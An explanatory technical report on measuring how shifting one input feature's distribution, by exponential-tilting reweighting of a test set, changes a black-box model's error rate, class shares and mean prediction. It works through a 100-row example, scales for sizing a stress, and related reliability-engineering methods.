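# Measuring how one input feature drives a model's error rate, class shares or average prediction

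## The question: which feature moves the model's totals?

People usually judge a trained prediction model by a few totals over a test set: its error rate, the share of cases it puts in each class, and its average prediction. These totals depend on the mix of cases in the set. To measure how much one input feature matters to them, an analyst can change that feature's distribution, for instance by raising its average, and see how the totals respond. Engineers first used this technique to find which uncertain quantity most threatens a structure's safety. Analysts now also use it to study prediction models whose inner workings are hidden or too complicated to follow.

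Suppose a mortgage lender uses a model to approve or refuse first-time buyers, and its applicants are getting older. In the United States, the median age of first-time buyers rose from 33 in 2021 to 40 in 2025, according to survey figures in Bloomberg Law's *US Median First-Time Homebuyer Age Now at Record-High of 40* (2025). Ludden (2026) reported in *First-time homebuyers remain scarce* that it was still at that record a year later. The lender wants to know whether its model will approve a larger share of these older applicants and whether it will make more mistakes. Instead of waiting to find out, it could recompute both figures now by giving older borrowers more weight in a set of past loans with known outcomes.

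This report studies a *black-box model*, a trained, fixed rule f that turns a row of feature values into a prediction and that the analyst examines only through its inputs and outputs. The *test set* consists of rows not used in training, each with its feature values and a label, the true outcome. An *aggregate* is any quantity averaged over those rows, and three matter most here. The error rate, the only one that needs labels, is the average of a score that is 1 when the prediction differs from the label and 0 when they agree. The share of a class is the average of a score that is 1 when the model puts the row in that class and 0 otherwise. The mean prediction is the average of f itself, which suits models that output a number, such as a house price. With two classes coded 0 and 1, it equals the share of class 1.

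A *stress* is a deliberate change to the distribution of one feature. The analyst can apply it by *reweighting*, which gives existing rows unequal weights without changing them, or by *moving rows*, which changes the feature's values and runs the model again. Plotting an aggregate against the size of the stress gives a *response curve*. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining machine learning models using entropic variable projection*, did this with a standard dataset on adults' incomes, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They raised the average age from about 38.6 to 45 with weights that grow with age, and the share of people for whom a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) predicted a high income rose. They concluded that age has a positive impact on having a higher income. That conclusion goes beyond what the calculation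 shows, as a small example will illustrate.

None of this explains a single prediction, such as why the model refused a particular applicant and what would change the decision. Methods that do are called *local*; Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast them with *global* methods, which describe how a model behaves on average over a dataset. Bachoc and colleagues regard the two as complementary, since an applicant cares little about the whole portfolio and a lender cannot learn how its model works by reading one explanation per customer. A lender could average local explanations, but this is slow and, more importantly, still gives no error rate for an older population. When Bachoc and colleagues averaged explanations for images of handwritten sevens, it took about 7 hours with LIME and 10 with SHAP, the two most popular local methods of the time,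 while reweighting the test set for all ten digits took 9 seconds.

The idea comes from reliability engineering. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, studied computer simulations of events such as a river flood that a dyke has to hold back. They shifted the mean of one uncertain input by exponential tilting, the smallest change of distribution that yields the new mean, and recomputed the probability of failure by reweighting simulations they had already run. Measures of this kind were later called perturbed-law indices. Fabrice Gamboa, a co-author of that paper, then worked with Bachoc to apply the idea to machine learning in the 2018 paper, published in its final form in 2023. They used the test set in place of the simulations and the error rate or class share in place of the probability of failure. Monteiro and Loubes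 (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, move the data rows instead of reweighting them.

### A table of 100 rows

This example uses a test set with 100 rows and two features, small enough to check by hand. X1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and X2 is either 0 or 1. The model predicts class 1 exactly when X2 is 1 and does not use X1. In the lender's case, X1 could be an age band, X2 could mark a large deposit, and class 1 could mean approval.

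| X1 | Rows | X2 = 1 (predicted class 1) | X2 = 0 (predicted class 0) | Errors where X2 = 1 | Errors where X2 = 0 | Class-1 share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 75% | 30% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 18% |

The baseline figures are a mean of 1 for X1, a class-1 share of 50% and an error rate of 18%.

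This report uses a few statistical terms, which the table can illustrate. The *distribution* of a feature lists its values and the share of rows with each. For X1, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The 95% *quantile* of a feature is the smallest value such that at least 95% of rows are at or below it. For X1, the 95% quantile is 2 and the 5% quantile is 0. The *covariance* of two features is the average product of their differences from their means, and it is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. The covariance of X1 and X2 is 0.2, because X2 is 1 in a quarter of the rows with X1 = 0 but in three quarters of the rows with X1 = 2.

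In a *weighted average*, some rows count for more than others. Each row's value is multiplied by its weight, and the sum of the results is divided by the sum of the weights. In a simple stress test by reweighting, rows with X1 = 0 get a weight of 0.5, rows with X1 = 1 a weight of 1, and rows with X1 = 2 a weight of 1.5. The mean of X1 then rises from 1 to 1.4, the class-1 share from 50% to 60%, and the error rate from 18% to 22%.

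A mean of 1.4 does not determine the weights, though. Weights of 0.75, 0 and 1.75 produce the same mean and the same class-1 share, but an error rate of 24%. The analyst needs a rule for choosing the weights, and the usual rule is to stay as close to the original distribution as the new mean allows, which requires a measure of closeness.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of a new distribution from an old one is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. It is finite only if the new distribution puts no mass where the old one had none. The divergence is 0.105 for the weights that keep all three values of X1 and 0.305 for the weights that drop the middle value.

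The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average penalty for moving the mass of one distribution to form the other, where the penalty grows with the distance moved. If the penalty equals the distance, adding 0.4 to X1 in every row gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.4. The KL divergence of the result is infinite, though, because no row had the value 0.4, 1.4 or 2.4 before.

### Use, variation and errors

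The question "Which feature matters?" has many meanings. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes them by stating what it would take, under each, for a feature not to matter at all. For a fixed model and its totals, three questions are especially easy to confuse: whether the model uses the feature, whether its outputs vary with the feature in the population, and whether its errors cluster at some of the feature's values.

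Whether a model uses a feature depends only on the rule f, not on the data or the population. A model does not use a feature if changing that feature, with the others held fixed, never changes a prediction. In the formal version given by Raskutti and colleagues, there is a function g of the remaining features such that f(x) = g(remaining features) for every possible input x. Equivalently, the largest gap in f between two inputs that differ only in that feature is zero. In the table, that gap is 0 for X1 and 1 for X2.

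Variation also depends on the population. The class-1 share rises from 25% to 50% to 75% as X1 goes from 0 to 2, even though the model doesn't use X1. The increase comes entirely from X2, which tends to be 1 when X1 is high. Variation is absent only if the prediction is statistically independent of the feature. When the feature is a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity, this condition is a fairness standard called demographic parity. Leaving age out of a lending model therefore does not guarantee equal approval rates across ages.

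A model can also use a feature that doesn't move its totals. For example, a model might predict class 1 when exactly one of two fair, independent coins shows heads. It uses both coins, but the class-1 share is 50% whether a given coin lands heads or tails. Raskutti and colleagues use this example for outcomes rather than predictions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate the confusion with real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using health-survey records of 25,535 people. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed two kinds of Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. BMI gets no credit if the calculation breaks the link between a feature and the others. It gets some credit if the calculation keeps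 that link, because BMI carries information about the inputs the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the contrast as the difference between what happens if we force a feature to a value and what we expect once we observe that value.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right calculation depends on the purpose, and their experiments support this. A loan applicant who wants a better decision needs to know which features the model uses. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of importance. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the calculation that breaks the links between features. When they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, the ranking that keeps those links recovered more of the 40.

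The lender's forecast depends on how the model's predictions vary with age. If older applicants tend to have larger deposits and the model uses deposits, approvals will rise as applicants get older, whether or not age is an input. This assumes that future older applicants will have deposits like those of today's older applicants, which may not be true of people who buy at 40 because they couldn't afford to at 33. Similarly, the rise in predicted high incomes that Bachoc and colleagues found shows that the predictions vary with age in that dataset, but it doesn't show whether the random forest uses age.

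The error rate varies with X1 but not with X2, the only feature the model uses. It is 10% at X1 = 0, 10% at X1 = 1 and 30% at X1 = 2, but 18% (9 errors in 50 rows) at either value of X2. An analyst who checked only the features the model uses would therefore miss the high error rate at X1 = 2. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subgroup whose average loss exceeds that of the whole population by more than a chosen threshold. The 40 rows with X1 = 2 qualify for any threshold below 12 percentage points. Reweighting to raise the mean of X1 exposed this slice by raising the error rate from 18% to 22%. Weights that depend only on X2 leave the error rate at 18%, however extreme they are.

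Using X1 would not reduce the model's errors on these 100 rows, even though errors are three times as common at X1's top value. Raskutti and colleagues measure what a feature adds by comparing the lowest loss attainable with it to the lowest attainable without it. Here the 100 rows are treated as the whole population, and the loss is the number of errors. In each of the six combinations of X1 and X2, the model agrees with at least half of the labels, so no rule based on both features can make fewer than the model's 18 errors. Since the model doesn't use X1, X1 adds nothing by this standard. Without X2, the best rule makes 34 errors. Cases at X1's top value are harder to classify from these two features, and a lender that wanted fewer mistakes among them would have to collect more information.

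## Reweighting the test set, step by step

Bachoc and colleagues reweight the test set so that a feature has the mean the analyst chooses, using the weights that give the smallest KL divergence from the original test set. They call this method *entropic variable projection*. Exactly one set of weights meets these conditions, and the analyst doesn't have to run the model again.

### The closest distribution with a given mean

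The test set has n rows. For row i, x_i is the value of the feature under stress, f_i is the model's prediction and y_i is the label. Every row starts with the same probability, 1/n. A new distribution gives row i the probability w_i/n, where the weights w_i average 1.

The analyst picks a target mean t and minimises the KL divergence from the test set over all distributions in which the feature has that mean. Any distribution that gives probability to unobserved rows, such as applicants with new combinations of age and income, has infinite divergence, so only reweightings of the existing rows remain. If row i has weight w_i, the divergence is the average of w_i log w_i over the rows.

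The solution is

w_i = exp(ξx_i) / Z(ξ), where Z(ξ) = (1/n) Σ exp(ξx_i).

The number ξ (xi) is the same for every row, and dividing by Z makes the weights average 1. This method is called exponential tilting. Each extra unit of the feature multiplies a row's weight by exp(ξ), so a positive ξ raises the feature's weighted mean and a negative ξ lowers it. At ξ = 0, every weight is 1.

Among all weights that give the feature mean t, the tilted weights w_i diverge least from the test set. To prove this, we take logarithms to get log w_i = ξx_i − log Z. This is linear in x_i, so its average is ξt − log Z under every distribution with mean t. Let v_i be any weights that give the feature mean t. Their divergence from the test set is the average of log v_i under the distribution they define, which equals the average of log(v_i/w_i) plus the average of log w_i under that same distribution. The first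 term is the divergence of v_i from the tilted weights, which is never negative and is zero only if the two sets of weights agree. The second term is the same for every choice of v_i, so the total is smallest when v_i = w_i.

We can check this on the 100-row table. Weights of 0.75, 0 and 1.75 gave X1 a mean of 1.4 with a divergence of 0.305. The tilted weights for the same mean are 0.526, 0.896 and 1.526, with a divergence of 0.103. The difference, 0.202, is exactly the first set's divergence from the tilted weights. The hand-picked weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have a divergence of 0.105, close to the minimum of 0.103.

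This result is much older than its use in machine learning. In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszar (1975) treated finding the closest distribution as projecting a distribution onto a convex set of distributions, which explains the word "projection" in the method's name. He worked out when a closest distribution exists and what form it takes. Bachoc and colleagues restate a simplified version of his theorem in their appendix and derive their own from it. Their main addition is to treat each row, together with its prediction and label, as one point of the distribution, so the weights apply directly to class shares and error rates.

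Rows with the same value of the stressed feature get the same weight, even if they differ in other ways. So when a lender stresses age, the mix of deposits, predictions and labels among 40-year-olds doesn't change, only their total weight. The stored predictions stay valid because f is a fixed rule.

Bachoc and colleagues consider it a major advantage that every row is real, since artificial rows may be unlike anything the model learned from. The advantage is limited because the new mix of rows may not resemble any population that will ever exist. Ethik AI's *How It Works*, the documentation for the authors' software, also warns that the smallest possible divergence may still be large.

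### Solving for xi

Only ξ is still unknown. It is the number that minimises the function

H(ξ) = log Z(ξ) − ξt.

The gradient of H, which for a single feature is just its slope, is the weighted mean of the feature minus the target:

H′(ξ) = Σ x_i exp(ξx_i) / Σ exp(ξx_i) − t.

The slope is zero exactly when the weighted mean equals t. The second derivative is the weighted variance of the feature, which is positive unless all rows share one value. H is therefore strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and has at most one lowest point. That point exists whenever t lies strictly between the feature's smallest and largest values in the test set. The KL divergence of the new distribution is minus the value of H at that point, so the analyst doesn't need to calculate it separately.

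Bachoc and colleagues find the minimum by gradient descent, which moves ξ downhill step by step. For a single feature, Newton's method takes very few steps. Each step adds to ξ the gap between the target and the current weighted mean, divided by the current weighted variance. To raise the mean of X1 from 1 to 1.5 in the table, it starts at ξ = 0, where the gap is 0.5 and the variance is 0.8, and moves to 0.625. The next two steps give 0.691 and 0.693, which matches the exact solution, log 2, to three decimals.

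According to Ethik AI, the method's software minimises the squared gap between the target and the weighted mean instead of H. This gives the same ξ, because the weighted mean always rises with ξ and so can equal the target only once. But the squared gap flattens out when ξ is far from the answer, which can stall a search, while H keeps a clear slope there.

If a feature has large values, such as income in dollars, the exponential of ξ times the feature overflows a computer's number format unless ξ is tiny. Subtracting the feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation first prevents this, and it changes ξ but not the weights. The software evidently rescales features in a similar way. In Ethik AI's example, ξ is 0.42 for a mean age of 45, and if age were measured in years, that value would make a 60-year-old count about 300,000 times as much as a 30-year-old.

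### The procedure on the table of 100 rows

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model once on every test row, and store each row's feature values, prediction and label.
2. Choose a feature and a target mean t between its smallest and largest values.
3. Starting from ξ = 0, compute exp(ξx_i) for every row and divide by the average of these numbers to get the weights.
4. Compute the weighted mean of the feature. If it is below t, raise ξ; if it is above t, lower ξ. Recompute the weights and repeat until the mean matches t.
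5. Compute the error rate, class shares or other aggregates with the final weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for other targets and features, and plot the response curves.

For the table, the search in steps 3 and 4 reduces to a quadratic equation. With r = exp(ξ), the rows at X1 = 0, 1 and 2 have weights in the ratio 1 : r : r², so the mean of X1 is (20r + 80r²) / (40 + 20r + 40r²). Setting this to 1.5 gives 2r² − r − 6 = 0, whose only positive solution is r = 2. Then Z = (40 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 40 × 4) / 100 = 2.4.

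| X1 | Rows | exp(ξ × X1) | Weight | Weighted rows | Class-1 share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 0.417 | 16.7 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.833 | 16.7 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 1.667 | 66.7 | 75% | 30% |
| All | 100 | 2.4 (average) | 1 (average) | 100 | 62.5% | 23.3% |

The class shares and error rates at each value of X1 are the same as before. Only the number of rows at each value has changed, which raises the overall class-1 share from 50% to 62.5% and the overall error rate from 18% to 23.3%.

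Of these two results, only the error rate depends on the KL rule. The class-1 share rises by 25 percentage points with each step of X1, so it would be 62.5% under any weights that depend only on X1 and raise its mean to 1.5. The error rate could be anywhere from 20%, if the weights dropped all the rows with X1 = 0, to 25%, if they dropped all the rows with X1 = 1. Even reversing the KL divergence, so that it measures how far the old distribution is from the new one, changes the error rate slightly, to 23.6%.

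The 23.3% is therefore the effect of raising the mean in one particular way. Bachoc and colleagues defend this method on the grounds that it keeps the reweighted data close to the training data and that the weights are easy to compute. These are sensible reasons for a default, but they don't imply that the ages of a lender's applicants will shift the way the exponential weights assume. A lender with a forecast of the whole age distribution should weight its rows to match that forecast instead.

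### Formulas for the aggregates

Once the weights are known, every aggregate is a weighted average or a ratio of two weighted averages. In the formulas below, 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and M is the weighted mean prediction. The last two columns give the values for the table before and after the stress.

| Aggregate | Formula | Mean of X1 = 1 | Mean of X1 = 1.5 |
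|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | (1/n) Σ w_i 1{f_i ≠ y_i} | 18% | 23.3% |
| Share of class j (here j = 1) | (1/n) Σ w_i 1{f_i = j} | 50% | 62.5% |
| True positive rate | Σ w_i 1{f_i = 1, y_i = 1} / Σ w_i 1{y_i = 1} | 82% | 82.6% |
| False positive rate | Σ w_i 1{f_i = 1, y_i = 0} / Σ w_i 1{y_i = 0} | 18% | 32.3% |
| False discovery rate | Σ w_i 1{f_i = 1, y_i = 0} / Σ w_i 1{f_i = 1} | 18% | 20.7% |
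| Mean prediction, M | (1/n) Σ w_i f_i | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Variance of predictions | (1/n) Σ w_i (f_i − M)² | 0.25 | 0.234 |
| Root mean square error | √((1/n) Σ w_i (f_i − y_i)²) | 0.424 | 0.483 |

Bachoc and colleagues intend the mean, variance and root mean square error for models that predict a number. When classes are coded 0 and 1, these measures add no information beyond the class-1 share and the error rate. For example, the root mean square error is then the square root of the error rate.

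Their paper's formula for the "false positive rate" is wrong. It divides by the number of predicted positives, which gives the *false discovery rate*, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The standard *false positive rate* divides by the number of rows whose true label is negative, as in the table above.

If label 1 means the borrower would repay, the false discovery rate is the share of approved applicants who won't repay, and the false positive rate is the share of non-repaying applicants whom the model approves. Both are 18% before the stress. Afterwards the false discovery rate is 20.7% and the false positive rate is 32.3%. Only 12 of the 40 rows with X1 = 2 have label 0, and the model approves 7 of those 12. Giving the rows with X1 = 2 more weight raises the weighted number of false positives from 9 to 12.9 and lowers the weighted number of rows with label 0 from 50 to 40.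 A lender that used the printed formula would miss most of the rise in the false positive rate.

The mistake also affects the paper's ROC curves. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve normally plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the analyst varies the score above which the model predicts class 1. Bachoc and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and vary the stress. With their printed formula, the horizontal axis shows the false discovery rate rather than the false positive rate. Even with the standard formula, the area under such a curve wouldn't measure how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, as it does for a normal ROC curve.

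An analyst can use recent cases whose outcomes are still unknown to compute the aggregates that don't need labels. If the analyst has the model but no data, Bachoc and colleagues suggest sampling inputs from a neutral distribution, such as a uniform one. This loses the method's main advantage, because independent uniform draws can produce unrealistic cases, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate.

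A test set is a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different curves. Bachoc and colleagues prove that the reweighted distribution approaches the one they would get from the whole population. The Wasserstein distance between the two shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(p+2)), where n is the number of rows and p is the number of features. With 14 features, halving that distance takes 65,536 times as many rows. This slow rate applies to the entire distribution, with all its features at once. Their proof also shows that ξ converges much faster, at the usual rate for an average, and so does a single aggregate such as the error rate. Its sampling error halves when the number of rows quadruples.

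### Several means, or a variance

The general theorem allows several conditions at a time. Let Φ be a list of k quantities that the analyst can compute for each row, and let t be a list of k target averages. The closest distribution has weights

w_i = exp(ξ₁Φ₁(i) + … + ξ_kΦ_k(i)) / Z,

with one ξ for each target. H becomes a function of k variables, and its gradient is the list of weighted means minus the list of targets. The theorem has two conditions. Some set of strictly positive weights must meet all the targets together, and no quantity on the list may be a linear function of the others. An analyst couldn't, for example, set separate targets for age in years and age in months.

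To stress the means of several features at once, the lender lists those features in Φ. It then no longer has to assume that future older applicants will have deposits like today's. Suppose it expects the mean of X1 to rise from 1 to 1.36 and the share of applicants with a large deposit (X2 = 1) to fall from 50% to 40%. The solution is exp(ξ₁) = 2, exp(ξ₂) = 0.4 and Z = 1.5. The approval share also falls from 50% to 40%, because this model approves exactly the applicants with large deposits, and the error rate rises to 24.9%. If the lender raises the mean of X1 to 1.36 but sets no target for deposits, the approval share instead rises to 59% and the error rate is 21.8%.

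To change a feature's variance without moving its mean, the analyst includes both the feature and its square in Φ. For a mean of m and a desired variance of v, the targets are m and m² + v. In the table, X1 has mean 1 and variance 0.8. Raising the variance to 0.9 gives weights of 1.125, 0.5 and 1.125, which shift the test set from the middle value toward the two extremes. The class-1 share stays at 50%, because the gain at X1 = 2 cancels the loss at X1 = 0. The error rate rises from 18% to 19%, which shows that changing the variance can reveal a weakness at the extremes even when the mean stays the same.

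Both targets are necessary. Ethik AI suggests a shortcut that sets Φ to only the squared distance from the original mean, (x − m)². That works for X1, whose distribution is symmetric. For a skewed feature such as income, most of the rows far from the mean have high incomes, so giving them extra weight also raises the mean. The stress then changes both the mean and the variance, and the resulting variance falls short of the target.

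For a yes/no feature, the analyst can calculate the weights without a search. To raise the share of ones from s to t, the analyst gives each row with a 1 the weight t/s and each row with a 0 the weight (1 − t)/(1 − s). Raising the share for X2 from 50% to 60%, for example, gives weights of 1.2 and 0.8. The mean of such a feature determines its variance, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. For a feature with several categories, such as occupation, the analyst can use the same formula by coding the category of interest as 1 and all the others as 0. The other categories keep their proportions relative to each other.

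Φ can also contain a product of two features, which controls their covariance and is useful when features are correlated. It can depend on the label and the prediction too (Loubes and Risser, 2022, *Explainability in Machine Learning Using Counterfactuals distributions*). An analyst can then reweight the test set to raise the model's error rate and see which features shift.

### Computing cost and software

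Each evaluation of H takes one pass over the rows, so the total running time grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features. Bachoc and colleagues timed the method on synthetic data with 21 stress levels per feature, using Python on an ordinary laptop without parallel computing.

| Features | Rows | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7.79 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 82.5 |
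| 10 | 100,000 | 7.93 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 86.0 |

At the smallest size, this is less than 4 milliseconds per set of weights. The times don't include running the model, which the analyst does once for each row. In the million-row case, moving rows instead would require 210 million predictions for 21 levels of 10 features, which could take far longer than 86 seconds if the model is a large neural network. In a separate test on 3 features and 2,000 rows, the method took about 4 seconds and Shapley values took about 110. That comparison used only one program for Shapley values and is weak evidence about faster ones. The method can be faster still for a feature with few distinct values, because the analyst can group equal values and sum over the groups, as the worked example did with three terms instead of 100.

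The original software for this method, XAI-ANITI's *ethik*, is an old but still available Python package. It is free under the GPL, an open-source licence, and the release on the Python package index is version 0.0.4, which requires Python 3.6 or later. The plot_influence function draws the response curve of the predictions, and plot_performance does the same for accuracy or a similar score. The documentation describes only targets for means, but an analyst can set several at once by putting the columns in one "group". Entering a feature and its square as two columns of the same group should therefore give a proper variance stress.

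The project was later renamed GEMS-AI. In slides from December 2022, Loubes and Risser listed version 1.0 as available and promised a version 2.0 for time series, text and fairness, but their code link still led to the ethik repository. ANITI, the Toulouse institute behind the project, lists GEMS-AI among its open-source libraries. The list is undated but mentions a 2024 version of another library, so ANITI was still offering GEMS-AI in 2024 or later.

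The package can also draw intervals around its curves. It repeats the calculation on random parts of the test set, for instance 80% of the rows each time, and reports the 5% and 95% quantiles of the results. These intervals are too narrow when the samples share most of their rows. If each sample contains 80% of the rows, drawn without replacement, the results spread only about half as widely as results from fresh test sets would. A bootstrap, which draws n rows with replacement and solves for ξ again each time, avoids this problem and takes only a few extra lines of code. An analyst who can't get the old package to run can also write the rest of the method in a few lines.

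## How far to stress a feature, and when it is too far

Suppose the lender raises its applicants' average age by one year and, separately, their average income by one dollar. Each average moves by one unit, but the two results don't show which feature matters more, because a year is a noticeable change in average age while a dollar is a negligible change in average income. The comparison also depends on the units, since measuring income in thousands of dollars makes one unit a thousand times as large. The analyst therefore needs a common scale for the size of a stress. The analyst also needs a limit on that size, because a large stress puts most of the weight on a few rows, and some targets can't be reached at all.

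### Scales for comparing features

Bachoc and colleagues propose the *stress level* τ (tau), which runs from −1 to 1 for every feature. At τ = 0 the mean stays where it is, at τ = −1 it moves to the feature's 5% quantile, and at τ = 1 it moves to the 95% quantile. If m is the current mean and q₅ and q₉₅ are the two quantiles, the target is

t = m + τ(m − q₅) for τ between −1 and 0,

t = m + τ(q₉₅ − m) for τ between 0 and 1.

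This scale is easy to explain and keeps the target within the bulk of the data, but its steps are uneven. In Ethik AI's example, the mean age is 38.5 and the two quantiles are 19 and 63, so changing τ by 1/3 shifts the mean age by 6.5 years when τ is negative and 8.2 years when it is positive. Even if approvals rose by the same amount with every year of average age, the response curve would be 25% steeper to the right of zero than to the left. That bend comes from the scale rather than the model, and it disappears if the analyst plots the aggregate against the mean age, as the accompanying software does when it draws a single feature.

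In their flood study, Lemaître and colleagues moved the mean of each input by up to one standard deviation in either direction, because the inputs (flow rate, river-bed friction and two water levels) all followed different distributions. They explain that a percentage change would not work. If two normal inputs both have a standard deviation of 1, but one has a mean of 1 and the other a mean of 10,000, a 10% increase moves the smaller mean by 0.1 standard deviations and the larger one by 1,000.

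Measuring a stress in standard deviations accounts for a feature's spread but not for the shape of its distribution. Exponential tilting can move a normal distribution any distance without changing its shape. Tilting a uniform distribution upward concentrates it near its upper end, and its mean can never move more than 1.73 standard deviations.

A third option is to give every feature the same KL divergence from its original distribution. Sergienko, Lemaître and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation*, did this to find which uncertain inputs matter most to the risk of a leak from underground carbon dioxide storage. In the notation used above for tilting, the analyst chooses a divergence K and solves

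ξt(ξ) − log Z(ξ) = K,

where t(ξ) is the weighted mean that ξ produces. The left side is zero at ξ = 0 and rises in both directions, so there is at most one solution for a higher mean and one for a lower mean. For a normal feature with standard deviation σ, the solutions are ξ = ±√(2K)/σ, and they move the mean by σ√(2K). Equal KL divergence and equal shifts in standard deviations are therefore the same thing for normal features, and they come apart for other shapes.

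In the 100-row table, raising the mean of X1 to 1.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.164 from the original distribution. A stress on X2 with the same divergence raises its share of ones from 50% to 77.8%. KL divergence measures how quickly an observer could notice the change. At 0.164, the observer would need to see about 18 applicants, on average, before their X1 values were 20 times as likely under the stressed distribution as under the original.

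Stressing features by equal KL divergence also has a limit, because tilting a feature upward can't produce a divergence larger than −log s, where s is the share of rows at the feature's highest value. If 90% of applicants already have a bank account, raising that share to 100% gives a divergence of 0.105, so the analyst can't stress this feature enough to match a divergence of 0.164 on another.

Equal KL divergence is the best of these scales for comparing continuous features, because it takes the whole distribution into account. But equal stresses aren't equally likely. A lender that expects average age to rise by five years and average income by 2% should apply those two changes, even if they are unequal on these scales.

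### Equal Fisher–Rao distance

All of these methods shift the mean. In *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis*, Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues (2020) object that this choice is arbitrary. EDF, the French electricity company they worked with, has to show regulators that its safety calculations hold up even if it has misjudged an input's distribution, and it could misjudge the spread as easily as the mean. They add that the same shift in the mean can give very different KL divergences for different distributions, which makes inputs hard to compare.

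They also reject an earlier solution by Perrin and Defaux, who converted every input to a standard normal variable, shifted that variable and converted it back. They rightly object that an engineer can't easily tell what a shift on the normal scale means in degrees or metres. But they wrongly argue that equal shifts on the normal scale can produce different KL divergences on the original scale. Converting between the two scales doesn't change KL divergence. By their own formula for the shifted density, a shift of d standard deviations has a divergence of d²/2, whatever the input's original distribution.

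Their alternative measures the size of a change by the *Fisher–Rao distance*. It starts from a family of distributions with a few parameters, such as the normal distributions with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A small change in the parameters counts as large if a sample would easily reveal it. For normal distributions, a small change of dμ in the mean and dσ in the standard deviation has length

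√(dμ² + 2dσ²) / σ.

Dividing by σ makes the same shift count for more in a narrow distribution, where it is easier to detect. The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path that gradually changes the parameters of one into those of the other.

The Fisher–Rao distance measures changes in mean and spread on one scale. Starting from any normal distribution, moving the mean by one standard deviation, doubling the standard deviation and halving it all give the same distance, √2 × log 2, or about 0.98. The KL divergence, by contrast, is 0.50 for the shift, 0.81 for the doubling and 0.32 for the halving.

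Gauchy and colleagues then consider every distribution in the family at a chosen distance from the original, a set that they call a Fisher sphere. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose an input and a distance.
2. Trace shortest paths away from the original distribution in 100 directions, by solving a system of differential equations, and stop each path at the chosen distance.
3. For each distribution reached, reweight the stored simulations by the ratio of the new density to the old one, and recompute the output of interest.
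4. Keep the largest and the smallest result.

An input therefore gets a range of effects at each distance instead of a single value. On a standard test function with three normal inputs, the largest effect of the third input came from widening its distribution and the smallest from narrowing it. Its mean barely changed in either case, so an analyst who shifted only the mean would have missed both effects.

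Their main case study is a nuclear reactor losing coolant through a break in its primary loop. The simulation program CATHARE2 computes the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel, and the safety case depends on the 95% quantile of that temperature. The study had 7 uncertain inputs and 1,000 stored runs. They stopped at a distance of 0.5 to keep at least 10 runs beyond the shifted quantile, which also kept them from measuring an increase of more than 4%. Inputs 3 and 7 had the most influence, whereas earlier studies that used the normal-scale conversion had ranked inputs 3 and 4 highest.

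Gauchy and colleagues attribute the difference to their search in all directions, but the evidence for this is weak. They give no confidence intervals for the reactor results, and the largest increase for input 7 is close to the 4% cap. They also write that input 7 is less influential under their method than in the earlier studies, which is hard to reconcile with its place among the top two.

The method assumes that the inputs are independent and that each follows a known family of distributions. It also takes several hours longer than shifting means. A lender's test set has correlated features with no known distribution families, so the lender can't apply the method directly. The objection behind the method still applies, and the lender can partly address it by stressing each feature's variance as well as its mean.

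### Targets that no weights can reach

Exponential tilting requires a target strictly between the feature's smallest and largest values, but the τ scale doesn't guarantee one. If more than 5% of the rows share the highest value, the 95% quantile equals the maximum, and the same problem arises when too many rows share the lowest value. This happens for most yes/no features and for features with few distinct values. Both features in the 100-row table have this problem, so τ = −1 and τ = 1 have no exact solution there.

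The mean of X1 approaches its maximum of 2 as τ approaches 1. At τ = 0.5, the mean is 1.5, ξ is 0.69 and the error rate is 23.3%. At τ = 0.9, the mean is 1.9, ξ is 1.97 and the error rate is 28.4%. As τ gets closer to 1, ξ grows without bound, the weights of the 40 rows with X1 = 2 approach 2.5, and all other weights approach zero. In the limit, the error rate is 30% and the class-1 share is 75%. No finite ξ produces this limiting distribution, but it is still the closest to the original among those with a mean of 2, at a KL divergence of 0.916.

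An analyst can therefore get the limiting value by averaging over the extreme rows directly. The chart should label the result as describing a subgroup, not a shifted population. If only one row has the highest value, the limit depends on that row alone and is useless as an estimate.

Features that are zero in more than 95% of rows cause a worse problem. Suppose that 3% of applicants have been bankrupt. The 5% and 95% quantiles are then both 0, and the mean of 0.03 lies above both. Raising τ from 0 to 1 lowers the share of bankrupt applicants from 3% to 0%, and so does lowering τ from 0 to −1. The two halves of the response curve are therefore mirror images, and neither shows what happens when bankruptcies become more common. Capital losses, which Bachoc and colleagues stressed in their income data, are at or near the 95% threshold, since only about one person in twenty reports any.

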